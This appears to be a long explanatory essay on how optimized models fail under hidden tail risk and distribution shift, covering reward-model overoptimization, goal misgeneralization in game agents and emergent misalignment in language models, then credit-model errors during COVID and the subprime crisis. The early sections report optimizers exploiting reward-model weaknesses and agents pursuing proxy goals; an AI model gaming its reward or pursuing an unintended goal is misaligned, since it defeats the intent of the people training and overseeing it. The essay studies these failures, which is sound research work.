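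### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model, and another 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot with Starling. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the result for Starling on random strings was ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for texts that Starling scored unusually highly. A chatbot that gave the best of these as 1 percent of its answers would gain only 0.026 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from its original behaviour. It could gain far more reward for the same divergence by favouring its better ordinary answers. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it can't rule out texts that would exploit the reward model more effectively.

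Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, the true value of the best model grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. This can fail without independence. Suppose true value *V* has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 for answers with *V* between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every value of *V*. Yet nearly all the answers with the very highest rewards are mediocre ones with a large error and a true value of at most 1.

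This kind of dependence may explain why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true performance declines under heavy optimization, even though open reward models seem to have light tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

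In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the theory by training a small language model against a reward model with roughly normal scores. They raised the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which preserved the ranking of answers but gave the rewards a heavy tail. Under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model, used as a proxy for true quality, rose at first and then collapsed. In a second experiment, they trained a model to exploit weaknesses in a reward model, and a heavier tail appeared without any artificial transformation. A reward model may therefore look safe on ordinary text but have a heavy tail on the text that an optimizer finds.

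Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of any answer much more heavily. The order-2 version is ln Σ *P*(*x*)²/*Q*(*x*), which is about 13.8 nats for the middle row of the table, compared with 0.021 for KL. With this penalty, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off. But Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, and the experiments gave both the same weight, so some of the improvement may have come simply from a stricter limit.

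Developers can also cap the reward to rule out a heavy tail, but this works badly when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its developers clipped its rewards to a fixed range. Like VaR, the clipped reward would ignore the size of losses beyond a cutoff.

### Models that tie on the test

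Hidden tail risk can arise even without errors in the reward. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

A standard epidemic model with transmission rate *β* and average infectious period *D* illustrates this. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D* per day, and early data reveal only that difference. The growth rate is 0.1 if *β* = 0.2 and *D* = 10 days, but also if *β* = 0.6 and *D* = 2 days, so both versions fit the early weeks equally well. They diverge as fewer people remain susceptible. The first version peaks with about 15 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5 percent. Data on how long patients stay infectious would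 help to choose between them, but more case counts from the same early weeks would hardly help.

Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this example, and far more settings of those numbers can reach the same average score. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, which determines things like a network's starting values. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was not a reliable guide to its accuracy on pixelated ones.

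A larger classifier, first trained on a much larger set of images, averaged 55.5 percent accuracy on the pixelated photographs, and its copies differed less. But on photographs with altered contrast, the standard deviation of its copies' accuracy was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. So better average performance did not reliably remove the differences between copies.

The same thing happened with a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Two copies that differed only in their random seed were similarly calibrated on images from the four types of camera in the training data, meaning their predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies about equally well. On images from a fifth type, their calibration differed markedly. A hospital buying one of these copies could not have told from the standard test which one it was getting.

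Selecting models by score did not favour these weaknesses, since a copy without them would have scored just as well. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failure, where good scores and good behaviour conflict. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. Selecting for high scores therefore favoured relying on the ink, which fails when the classifier sees patients before a doctor has marked them.

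Retraining a model with different seeds is an easy way to get a clue about which kind of weakness it has. If the copies fail in different ways, the score probably didn't determine the behaviour. If they all fail in the same way, selection is one possible reason, but not the only one.

### A goal that was right only in training

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the right-hand end and was the only source of reward. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

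Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. It requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. An agent that had merely become incompetent would have run into an obstacle or got stuck. A competent agent with the wrong goal could do more damage because it can use its skills to reach states that an incompetent one would not.

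An average success rate can easily hide an agent's failure to learn the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, found that a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13 percent of the levels where the coin was placed randomly. The agent often picked up the coin because it happened to be on the way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 percent of the levels, and the small difference may only reflect the standard agent's better avoidance of monsters and lava.

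Low scores alone don't prove that an agent has the wrong goal. In one game, agents earn rewards for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained where keys were scarce hoarded keys when keys became plentiful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examined this failure by counting the keys in the agent's inventory on levels with at most three reachable chests, where a fourth key is useless. The counts suggested that the agents were still capable but were pursuing keys.

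In CoinRun, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on every training level, so the score did not favour the wrong goal. Yet agents trained from different seeds behaved the same way. In a maze experiment, an agent that had learned to seek a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so colour was evidently easier to learn with that network and training method. Such biases are the other reason copies can all fail in the same way.

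If a proxy goal is easier to learn than the intended one, an agent that follows it may score better when training time is short. The score then favours the proxy, at least for a while, and the distinction between behaviour that the score selects and behaviour that it leaves undetermined becomes less clear.

When two goals score equally in training, adding a small number of levels where they differ should be enough to separate them, because the intended goal scores higher on those levels and no worse on the rest. This fits CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the target was usually near the upper right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the area where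 the target could appear became quite large, even though this lowered their reward. A bias in what agents learn can evidently outweigh a modest difference in reward.

These experiments used small game-playing networks. Later work has found broader failures in language models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a line of research in which training a model on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice or ways to cheat a reward, made it misbehave on many unrelated subjects.

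Barzdukas and colleagues built an artificial example to study how this happens. They taught a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they carry the label A and refuses if they carry the label B. "Bob" does the reverse. At first, the model imitated each character about half the time. After the researchers rewarded correct answers to A questions only, it imitated Alice almost always. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The same pattern appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

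If a model is a mixture of fixed policies with weights *w*ᵢ and average rewards *r*ᵢ, training changes the parameter behind each weight at a rate of *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*), where *r̄* is the mixture's average reward. The weight of any policy that scores below the best one eventually shrinks toward zero. If two policies tie for the best score, the one with the larger starting weight gains more weight relative to the other, so the model's state before training influences the outcome.

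Refusing B questions added nothing to Alice's score on A. The refusals spread because the policy that did well also refused B questions, and no policy in the mixture answered both. Whether training selects a harmful behaviour can therefore depend on which other behaviours are available to the model. In another experiment, with questions labelled by year, a model trained on 2025 questions performed poorly on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 questions did not fix its performance on 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like these, but they show that retraining on each new period doesn't necessarily prepare a model for the next.

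### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence against making too much of these failures comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They evaluated more than 3,000 image models on familiar data and on data that differed in some way, such as newly collected photographs or satellite images from later years. In most cases, accuracy on the familiar data predicted accuracy on the shifted data almost perfectly. For 1,060 models trained on a collection called CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer imitation of it, the fit had an *R*² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. For the satellite images, it was 0.984. (These fits use a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0 and 100 percent.)

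On a plot of accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on the original data, old methods and modern neural networks often fell on the same line. Changing the size of the training set or the length of training only moved a model along that line. Accuracy usually dropped on the shifted data, but the drop was predictable, and the model with the better average before the shift was nearly always the better choice afterward. If hidden exposures were common and large, the points should have been scattered.

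The results from the 50 copies of ResNet-50 are compatible with this. A line through models that range from poor to excellent can fit very well and still leave differences between equally good ones. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a line could explain little of the differences between them. The size of those differences also depends on the shift. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was only 0.2 points.

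For some shifts in the data, a model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of its accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Models that were 95 percent accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, to 95 percent on the new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed their samples.

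Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, lowering *R*² to 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, *R*² rose to 0.93. They had predicted this from a simple model of the data in which each class forms a normally distributed cloud. If a shift moves the clouds in a random direction and rescales them evenly, accuracies before and after the shift fall close to a line, and the fit improves as the number of dimensions grows. Accuracies can depart from the line if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, or if someone picks the shift's direction knowing which models it will affect.

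That last condition matters for selected exposures. A random shift is unlikely to affect the one feature a model depends on. But if the feature that raised the score is also the one that changes, as with the ink marks, the shift is not random with respect to the model, and the models whose scores rose most because of the feature can have the largest drops when it disappears.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. Choosing among those models by accuracy on familiar data would have missed the ones that did best on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the same reversal by combining wrong labels in the training data with a misleading feature, for example by colouring handwritten digits so that the colour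 usually matched the label. The reversal also appeared in satellite images. Models that did better on familiar data again did better on shifted data when the labels were correct, or when training on the satellite images stopped before the model had fitted all the wrong labels.

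## What happened to credit models during COVID?

Lenders use trained models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to set aside for losses. In the spring of 2020, conditions changed for nearly all of these models within a few weeks. Economists have since compared the models' predictions with what borrowers did.

### How a score and a loss forecast work

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall behind. *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021), a Boston Fed paper, studies the Equifax Risk Score, which reflects the chance that a borrower will become 90 or more days late on a debt within the next 24 months. A higher score means less risk. The formula is secret, but scores of this kind generally depend on payment history, length of credit history, number and types of loans, and balances owed.

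To build a scoring model, a lender takes old loans with known outcomes and fits a formula that links each borrower's details to whether that borrower defaulted. The traditional choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each detail by a weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Many newer models combine hundreds of small decision trees, which can pick up effects that depend on several details at once. Both kinds of model use data that are out of date from the start. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a model predicting default within 12 months of a loan is built on data that are already 12 months old when the model comes into use.

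Accuracy is a poor way to judge a credit model. *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?* (Rau and Shuaib, 2022) explains that if 98 percent of borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 98 percent accurate but misses every default. Lenders often use the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

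A loss forecast has to predict an amount. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the amount owed at default, times the share the lender fails to recover. A 3 percent chance of default on $10,000, with half recovered, gives an expected loss of $150. Because default rates rise and fall with the economy, most large loss models also use economic variables. For example, the model in *Model Risk Under CECL* (Canals-Cerdá, 2026) sorts car loans into eight risk groups and predicts the number of defaults in each from the state's unemployment rate and its change over six months. Modellers fit it to past levels of default, so it needs to be calibrated, whereas a score can rank borrowers well without being calibrated.

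Suppose a lender has 500 safe borrowers with a predicted default rate of 2 percent and 500 risky ones with a predicted rate of 10 percent, so it expects 60 defaults. If both rates turn out to be half as high, only 30 borrowers default, and the model is poorly calibrated because it predicted twice as many. But it ranks borrowers about as well as expected, with an AUC of 0.67 instead of 0.68, because the risky group still defaults five times as often as the safe one.

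American banks had just become more dependent on loss forecasts. Under the old accounting rules, a bank held an allowance, a reserve against bad loans, only for losses that were already probable. A new standard, current expected credit loss (CECL), requires banks to use an economic forecast and hold an allowance for the losses they expect over a loan's life. The largest banks had to adopt CECL after 15 December 2019, a few months before the lockdowns. The switch alone raised allowances by about 30 percent on average.

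### Unemployment rose and defaults fell

US unemployment rose from 3.5 percent at the start of 2020 to 4.4 percent in March and 14.7 percent in April, when Nevada's rate reached 28.5 percent. Professional forecasters' predictions of unemployment a year ahead were off by as much as 9 percentage points. The largest previous error, from the Great Recession of 2007–09, was 4 points.

Many loss models relied on unemployment because it had predicted defaults so well. In *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (deRitis, 2020), an economist at Moody's Analytics recalled that when unemployment rose, defaults would very likely rise by a similar magnitude a few months later. When unemployment jumped in March and April, the models predicted soaring defaults. Banks raised their allowances, and those under CECL raised them faster and much further than those still on the old rules.

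But borrowers kept paying. Charge-offs, debts that banks write off as uncollectable, fell from what were already record lows. In *Credit Card Delinquencies Decline and Defaults Remain Resistant to the Pandemic*, an article for the US bank regulator OCC, Becnel (2021) noted that late credit card payments declined in 2020, unlike in past recessions.

One reason was that the government sent cash to households and expanded unemployment benefits. As a result, many people who lost their jobs kept their income, and some had more than before. Lockdowns also left people with fewer ways to spend money.

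The other reason was forbearance, in which a lender lets a borrower temporarily pause or reduce payments without treating the missed payments as a default. The borrower still owes the money. The CARES Act, the main US relief law, made forbearance widely available for government-backed mortgages and student loans, and required lenders to keep reporting these borrowers as up to date. Private lenders offered similar help on car loans and credit cards, as did British lenders through "payment holidays".

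Unemployment then fell by about a percentage point a month for several months. Allowances under CECL peaked in the second quarter of 2020 and fell considerably during 2021.

### Why the loss forecasts failed

Bad economic forecasts were only part of the problem. Canals-Cerdá, an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, separated forecast error from model error by giving a model the true path of unemployment, as if the bank had known it in advance. The data covered car loans from banks and credit unions, and came from a 5 percent sample of Americans with credit histories. The model was trained on loans made between 2001 and 2017, and predicted the share of each year's new loans that would default within nine quarters.

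The model with economic variables fitted well for loans made up to 2018. For later loans, whose first nine quarters overlapped with the pandemic, it predicted a sharp rise in defaults that did not happen. A version without economic variables, trained on the same loans, was much more accurate. Its projections were almost the same as those of a full model trained on data up to 2020. The learned effect of unemployment therefore caused much of the error.

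deRitis explains this as a missing variable. Borrowers stop paying when they lose income, and unemployment had merely been a convenient sign of lost income. In Canals-Cerdá's notation, the default rate depends on the loans *s*, the economy *m* and government assistance *g*. Pre-pandemic models left out *g* because the data contained no assistance of this kind. In 2020, *g* rose because *m* got worse, since governments do more when a crisis looks more severe.

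If each extra percentage point of unemployment had always added 0.2 points to the default rate, a rise in unemployment from 3.5 to 14.7 percent would add 2.2 points to the forecast default rate. But if benefits replace the lost wages, the true effect may be close to zero, and a larger sample of loans from before 2020 would not have revealed this.

Credit card models had the same problem. Sengupta and Wheeler (2024), in *Credit card loss forecasting*, used monthly account data from the largest US card banks for 2008 to 2018 to build models that mimicked the banks' usual designs, then applied them to 2019–2021. Many banks had made large errors in 2020, and the main economic inputs in many of their models were measures of the labour market. Their loss forecasts therefore failed together, just as a common shock can hit many hedge funds at once.

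Sengupta and Wheeler reduced the errors significantly with two changes. They added economic measures from outside the labour market, and they adjusted the inputs to capture sustained shifts rather than temporary swings, so that a jump in unemployment that reverses within months counts for less. The new models did about as well as the old ones on earlier data, including the Great Recession. Sengupta and Wheeler believe such models will also be more robust in future downturns. That is plausible, but they chose the changes after seeing what went wrong in 2020, and the next crisis may break a different relation that the models rely on.

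### The errors were mostly too cautious

The best-known errors in 2020 were predictions of too much loss, and a bank that believed its model ended up with more money in reserve than it needed. The events of that year show that a relationship learned over decades can break within weeks, but they don't show that large losses had been building up undetected.

Setting allowances too high also has drawbacks. Allowances reduce reported profits, and banks had warned before the pandemic that a gloomier forecast under CECL could lead them to tighten lending. Canals-Cerdá cites research that found no significant evidence of a direct effect on lending during the pandemic, though regulators had temporarily relaxed some rules to soften the impact.

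Canals-Cerdá compared models with and without unemployment as an input, using charge-offs at the 100 largest card-issuing banks. The model with unemployment fitted somewhat better in normal times and adjusted more quickly in the Great Recession. The model without it, which used only recent late payments and charge-offs, fitted much better during the pandemic. Anyone choosing between the two on pre-2020 data would have had good reason to prefer the model with unemployment, so optimization selected the dependence that made it fail in the pandemic.

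Relying on unemployment to forecast loan losses still differs from selling puts. Capital Decimation Partners earned its premiums by accepting a loss in a crash, whereas the loss models used unemployment because it predicted defaults, including in the worst recession on record for these loans. Removing it would have made the forecasts worse in the kind of crisis that bankers had most reason to expect.

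The errors in the Great Recession were more dangerous. A car-loan model trained only on loans made in 2001–05, when unemployment was mostly low, did poorly once unemployment and defaults rose. Canals-Cerdá also calculated lifetime forecasts of the kind CECL requires, using actual economic conditions for the first nine quarters and average conditions after that. The forecasts were too low for loans made around the Great Recession, because defaults stayed high for longer than nine quarters. So the same type of model can be wrong in either direction, depending on how conditions change.

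### Scores went up

Loss forecasts rose sharply in 2020, while the same households' credit scores improved. The average household score in Kowalik and colleagues' data was flat at around 712 until March 2020, then rose seven points by September. The lowest scores gained the most, rising 16 points at the 5th percentile, compared with 5.5 at the median and almost none at the 95th. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, scores took three years to make the same relative gain.

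Credit scores did not use the unemployment rate, so the rise in unemployment that threw off the loss models did not directly affect them. The scores did depend on credit card utilization, the share of a card's limit that the borrower is using. Borrowers at every score level were paying down their cards, and those with the lowest scores did so most. A drop of 10 percentage points in utilization was associated with a score increase of about 9 points. Kowalik and colleagues estimate that lower utilization explains 30 to 45 percent of the rise in scores in the second quarter of 2020.

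Spending data suggest why. Low-income households cut their spending by 29 percent at the start of the pandemic but were back to normal by the end of June, while their card balances kept falling, so government support was probably helping them pay off debt. High-income households were still spending 12.5 percent less than in January, so for them the lockdowns may have mattered more than government support.

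Forbearance greatly reduced the damage that missed mortgage payments did to credit scores. In 2019, a household with no other late debts lost 13.7 points after missing its first quarter of mortgage payments, while a similar household in forbearance in 2020 lost 0.9. But fewer than 2 percent of households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying, so this had little effect on the average score. Kowalik and colleagues calculate that if all of these households had taken a 13-point penalty, the average would have risen by 4.14 points between March and June instead of 4.4.

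For these households, though, a score no longer reflected whether they were paying. Someone who had paid nothing since March could have the same score as someone who had paid every month. Kowalik and colleagues warned that scores had become less informative about these borrowers, whom lenders should watch more closely. They also thought the general rise in scores might reverse once support ended. The later performance of loans made using these scores is a separate matter from the 2020 errors.

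### Did the ranking survive?

Canals-Cerdá's car-loan model still mostly ranked 2020 loans correctly by risk, although it did slightly worse than in most earlier years. Its eight risk groups had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.84 for every year's loans from 2001 to 2020, with the lowest values in 2006–09 and 2020. However, the sample used to define the groups included loans from all of these years, so this is weaker evidence than a test of groups fixed before the pandemic.

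Rau and Shuaib found a larger drop when they studied 591,400 loans from a British peer-to-peer platform, which matches borrowers with individual lenders and takes no credit risk itself. Their models predicted whether a borrower would fall more than three months behind within nine months of taking out the loan. Most had an AUC above 0.70 before the pandemic, and the best came close to 0.80. The AUC fell by an average of 0.08 in the Covid period, which left most models well above chance.

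Rau and Shuaib retrained these models every quarter on loans from the previous six months, which no real lender could have done, because it takes nine months to find out whether a loan has defaulted within nine months. A real lender would have had to use older data, and its model's ranking accuracy might well have fallen further.

Defaults were hardest to predict on short loans. Before the pandemic, the AUC was 0.067 lower for short loans than for long ones, and the gap doubled to 0.134 during the pandemic. Monthly repayments take a larger share of income on short loans (25 percent more on a one-year loan than on a five-year one), so a sudden loss of income is more likely to cause a default. The models used only information available when the borrower applied, so they could not account for a job lost three months later.

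Rau and Shuaib also found that most of the relations the models had learned persisted, and total debt was usually the most important predictor both before and during the pandemic. But before the pandemic, people who used more of their credit limits had been more likely to default, and in the first six months of Covid that relation disappeared. American scores were rising at the time largely because people were using less of their limits. The two findings concern different countries and types of loan, so they can't be combined directly, but they raise the possibility that scores were rising because of a signal that had temporarily become somewhat less predictive of default.

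The evidence from mortgages is harder to interpret. Kündig and Sigrist (2024), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, used loans that the US mortgage company Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed. Ranking got considerably worse in 2020 for every model they tried, then recovered. Recorded defaults also spiked that year, which apparently contradicts the fall in late payments elsewhere. However, they counted a loan as in default once it was at least 90 days behind, which can include loans whose borrowers had paused payments with the lender's permission. If such loans contributed to the spike, part of the drop in ranking comes from a change in what a recorded default means. The spike also affected later predictions, and all the models forecast very high worst-case losses for 2021.

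*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) raises the same concern about forbearance and does not assume which way it distorts the records. Among the loans it covers, 0.68 percent of those made in 2020 and 1.00 percent of those made in 2021 defaulted, with no surge like that of 2008.

### Did machine learning do better?

More flexible models did somewhat better at ranking borrowers. Rau and Shuaib compared logistic regression with several machine-learning methods, and the two built from decision trees gave the best rankings overall. All the models got worse when the pandemic began, so flexibility improved initial performance but did not prevent the decline. On loans made in 2020 and 2021, a more flexible model in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* had an AUC only about 0.005 higher than a simpler one. Amed and colleagues, whose data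 are not specific to the pandemic, also found that tree-based models ranked borrowers best but needed frequent updates to stay ahead. Logistic regression and neural networks lost more of their performance over time.

Dropping the economic inputs improved predictions of the level of default more than any choice of algorithm did. The car-loan model that failed in 2020 was simple, with eight groups and two economic variables, and a team could fit it in minutes. Its weakness was its dependence on unemployment, which a far more complex model could easily have shared.

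In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that together held about 88 percent of UK bank assets. The Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports that around 35 percent of them said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. The survey did not measure how much performance had fallen or how important the affected models were, and it does not show that machine learning did worse than older methods. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, think the cause was probably large movements in unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which meant that banks also had to recalibrate traditional models.

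Half of the banks said machine learning had become more important to them because of the pandemic, and none said it had become less important. Small banks in particular were using outside suppliers more. Bholat and colleagues warn that if many banks buy the same model, they may all make the same mistakes.

### Overrides and overlays

Banks had to publish allowances every quarter, so they could not wait for new models. Canals-Cerdá cites a report that US banks take 12 weeks on average to validate a model in the most important category, and staff who do this work are especially stretched in a crisis. Banks instead adjusted the results by hand, using overrides, which replace a model's output with someone's judgement, and management overlays, which add an amount to the output or subtract one from it.

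deRitis described three stopgaps in August 2020. A bank could run the model as usual and then override the result, but nobody knew what a reasonable adjustment was for an event without precedent. It could instead feed the model an "effective unemployment rate", lowered to allow for people who had lost their jobs but were receiving benefits. This was harder to justify than an open adjustment at the end, and auditors were more likely to object. Or, if it trusted the forecasts for the first and third quarters but not the second, it could draw a line between them. That assumes the quarter in the middle was unremarkable, which is a strange thing to assume about the spring of 2020.

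Another approach was to keep the models and reinterpret their output. *Adjusting loss forecasts for the impacts of government assistance and loan forbearance* accepts that the models "dramatically overpredicted losses", but treats their forecasts as an upper bound on what would have happened without support. It then estimates the effect of the support separately and subtracts it. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the upper bound is hard to check because nobody observed the pandemic without support.

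Overlays made much of the forecast depend on judgement, which other people could not test as they could a model. Canals-Cerdá reviewed the public reports of ten large US banks and found that the banks had generally been cautious. They often declined to count the full benefit of current or future support because they feared it was only delaying losses. Support probably reduced losses more than they had expected. Canals-Cerdá also cites research that found more accounting noise and reporting bias among banks that had adopted CECL.

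Canals-Cerdá recommends keeping several models, including simple ones that rely less on economic data, and comparing them when conditions change. In 2020, a forecast based on recent late payments would have been a useful warning that the main model had gone wrong. The drawback of using such a forecast all the time is that it reacts too slowly when an ordinary recession begins.

Banks also had to decide whether to train their models on pandemic data. Some left it out because defaults no longer tracked the economy. A model trained without it is likely to overpredict defaults again if the government steps in again. But including the data may be riskier. A model that learns from 2020 that borrowers can withstand 14 percent unemployment will fit the longer record better, so anyone choosing models by fit will prefer it. If unemployment next surges with less government support, that model will predict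 too few defaults, and the bank will have set aside too little for losses.

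## When did losses missed by credit models appear?

In 2020, loss models mostly predicted too many defaults. Predicting too few is more dangerous for lenders and investors. Models predicted far too few defaults on the subprime mortgages that American lenders made before the 2008 financial crisis. They may also have predicted too few on loans made from 2021 on, when pandemic relief had raised credit scores and kept many missed payments off borrowers' records.

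### Subprime mortgages

A mortgage lender can use both hard and soft information about an applicant. Hard information is anything the lender can document and pass on, such as a credit score or a tax return. Soft information is what a loan officer learns but can't prove to anyone else, for example that the applicant's job looks insecure or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that lenders had little reason to collect soft information once they expected to sell most of their loans to investors, a practice called securitization.

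Suppose 100 people with identical credit scores and down payments apply for a mortgage. Eighty of them have a 5 percent chance of defaulting and the other 20 have a 50 percent chance. A lender that plans to keep its loans interviews everyone and turns down the 20, so 5 percent of its loans default. A lender that plans to sell its loans gets a price based only on the recorded details, because buyers can't check what came up in an interview. If it skips the interviews, it saves money and has 100 loans to sell instead of 80, but 14 percent of the loans default. A model fitted to the first lender's loans predicts 5 percent for both lenders, because the recorded details are the same.

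In Rajan and colleagues' theory, investors anticipate this and pay less for the loans, but it surprises people who rely on a statistical model from when lenders still interviewed borrowers.

Lenders sold about 30 percent of new subprime mortgages to investors in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006. Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to about 267,500 loans made between 1997 and 2000, when the share sold averaged about 35 percent. The model used the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the interest rate, the type of loan and how fully the borrower had documented income and assets. The researchers used the same model, unchanged, to predict defaults within two years on about 2.6 million loans made between 2001 and 2006. Lenders had sold all the loans in the data, but in the early years a lender could not be sure which loans investors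 would buy, so it had reason to screen all its loans.

| Year of loan | Average credit score | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 639 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

The model's error grew every year, from 4 percentage points for loans made in 2001 to more than 25 for those made in 2006. Until 2003, anyone watching only the default rate would have thought the loans were getting safer. Credit scores were rising too. Meanwhile, the share of loans with incomplete documentation rose from 26 percent in 2001 to 44 percent in 2006.

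Interest rates also suggest that lenders were using less soft information. In 1997, credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained only 3 percent of the variation in rates. By 2006, they explained 50 percent. Two borrowers with the same low score had once paid quite different rates, presumably because loan officers knew something about them that the data didn't include. Those differences shrank over time, especially at low scores, where soft information matters most. This counts against the idea that cheaper funding simply led lenders to lend to riskier borrowers, because lenders who knew which borrowers were riskier would have charged them more.

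### Was it only the fall in house prices?

The sharp fall in house prices from 2007 certainly caused defaults, but it can't explain the errors for loans made up to 2004, because the national index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, then added the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years. Refitting alone left errors of 8.3 points for 2005 loans and 15.1 for 2006 loans. Adding the price changes reduced these to 4.9 and 6.1. Falling prices therefore account for about 40 percent of the refitted model's error for 2005 loans and 60 percent for 2006 loans.

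Another possible problem is that the model treats a low interest rate as a sign of a safe borrower. Mortgage rates fell for nearly everyone in the early 2000s, which would have lowered the predictions without making anyone safer.

Comparing loans by documentation is less open to this objection, because rates fell for all borrowers. If lenders had stopped collecting soft information, the errors should have been largest for borrowers with little hard information on file. For loans made in 2001 and 2002, the errors were about the same with and without full documentation. For 2006 loans, a refitted model was off by 20.1 points on poorly documented loans and 9.8 on fully documented ones, although both kinds were concentrated in much the same neighbourhoods. For poorly documented loans made in 1999 and 2000, before the securitization boom, Rajan and colleagues found an average error of under one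 point.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitization is the main explanation. They trained models on mortgages from each year between 2004 and 2016 separately and tested each model on every year, which gave 169 combinations. They used logistic regression and a random forest, a machine-learning model built from 2,000 decision trees. Both could be very inaccurate outside the year they were trained on, even for loans made after 2008, when the private market for securitized mortgages had almost disappeared. The random forest failed even though Kiefer and Mayock gave it the actual later path of house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment.

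Kiefer and Mayock think models fail because the link between what a lender can see at application and what later happens to the borrower's finances keeps changing. They warn that this is a serious risk for financial technology firms, which rely heavily on these models to approve loans.

Their results show that a large error does not by itself prove that lenders had changed their behaviour. The stronger evidence for Rajan and colleagues' explanation is where the errors were largest. A gap between well and poorly documented loans opened up as securitization spread, which a general instability in mortgage models wouldn't obviously produce. Borrowers with poor documentation may also have been more vulnerable to a downturn, but the gap remained when Rajan and colleagues allowed for house prices.

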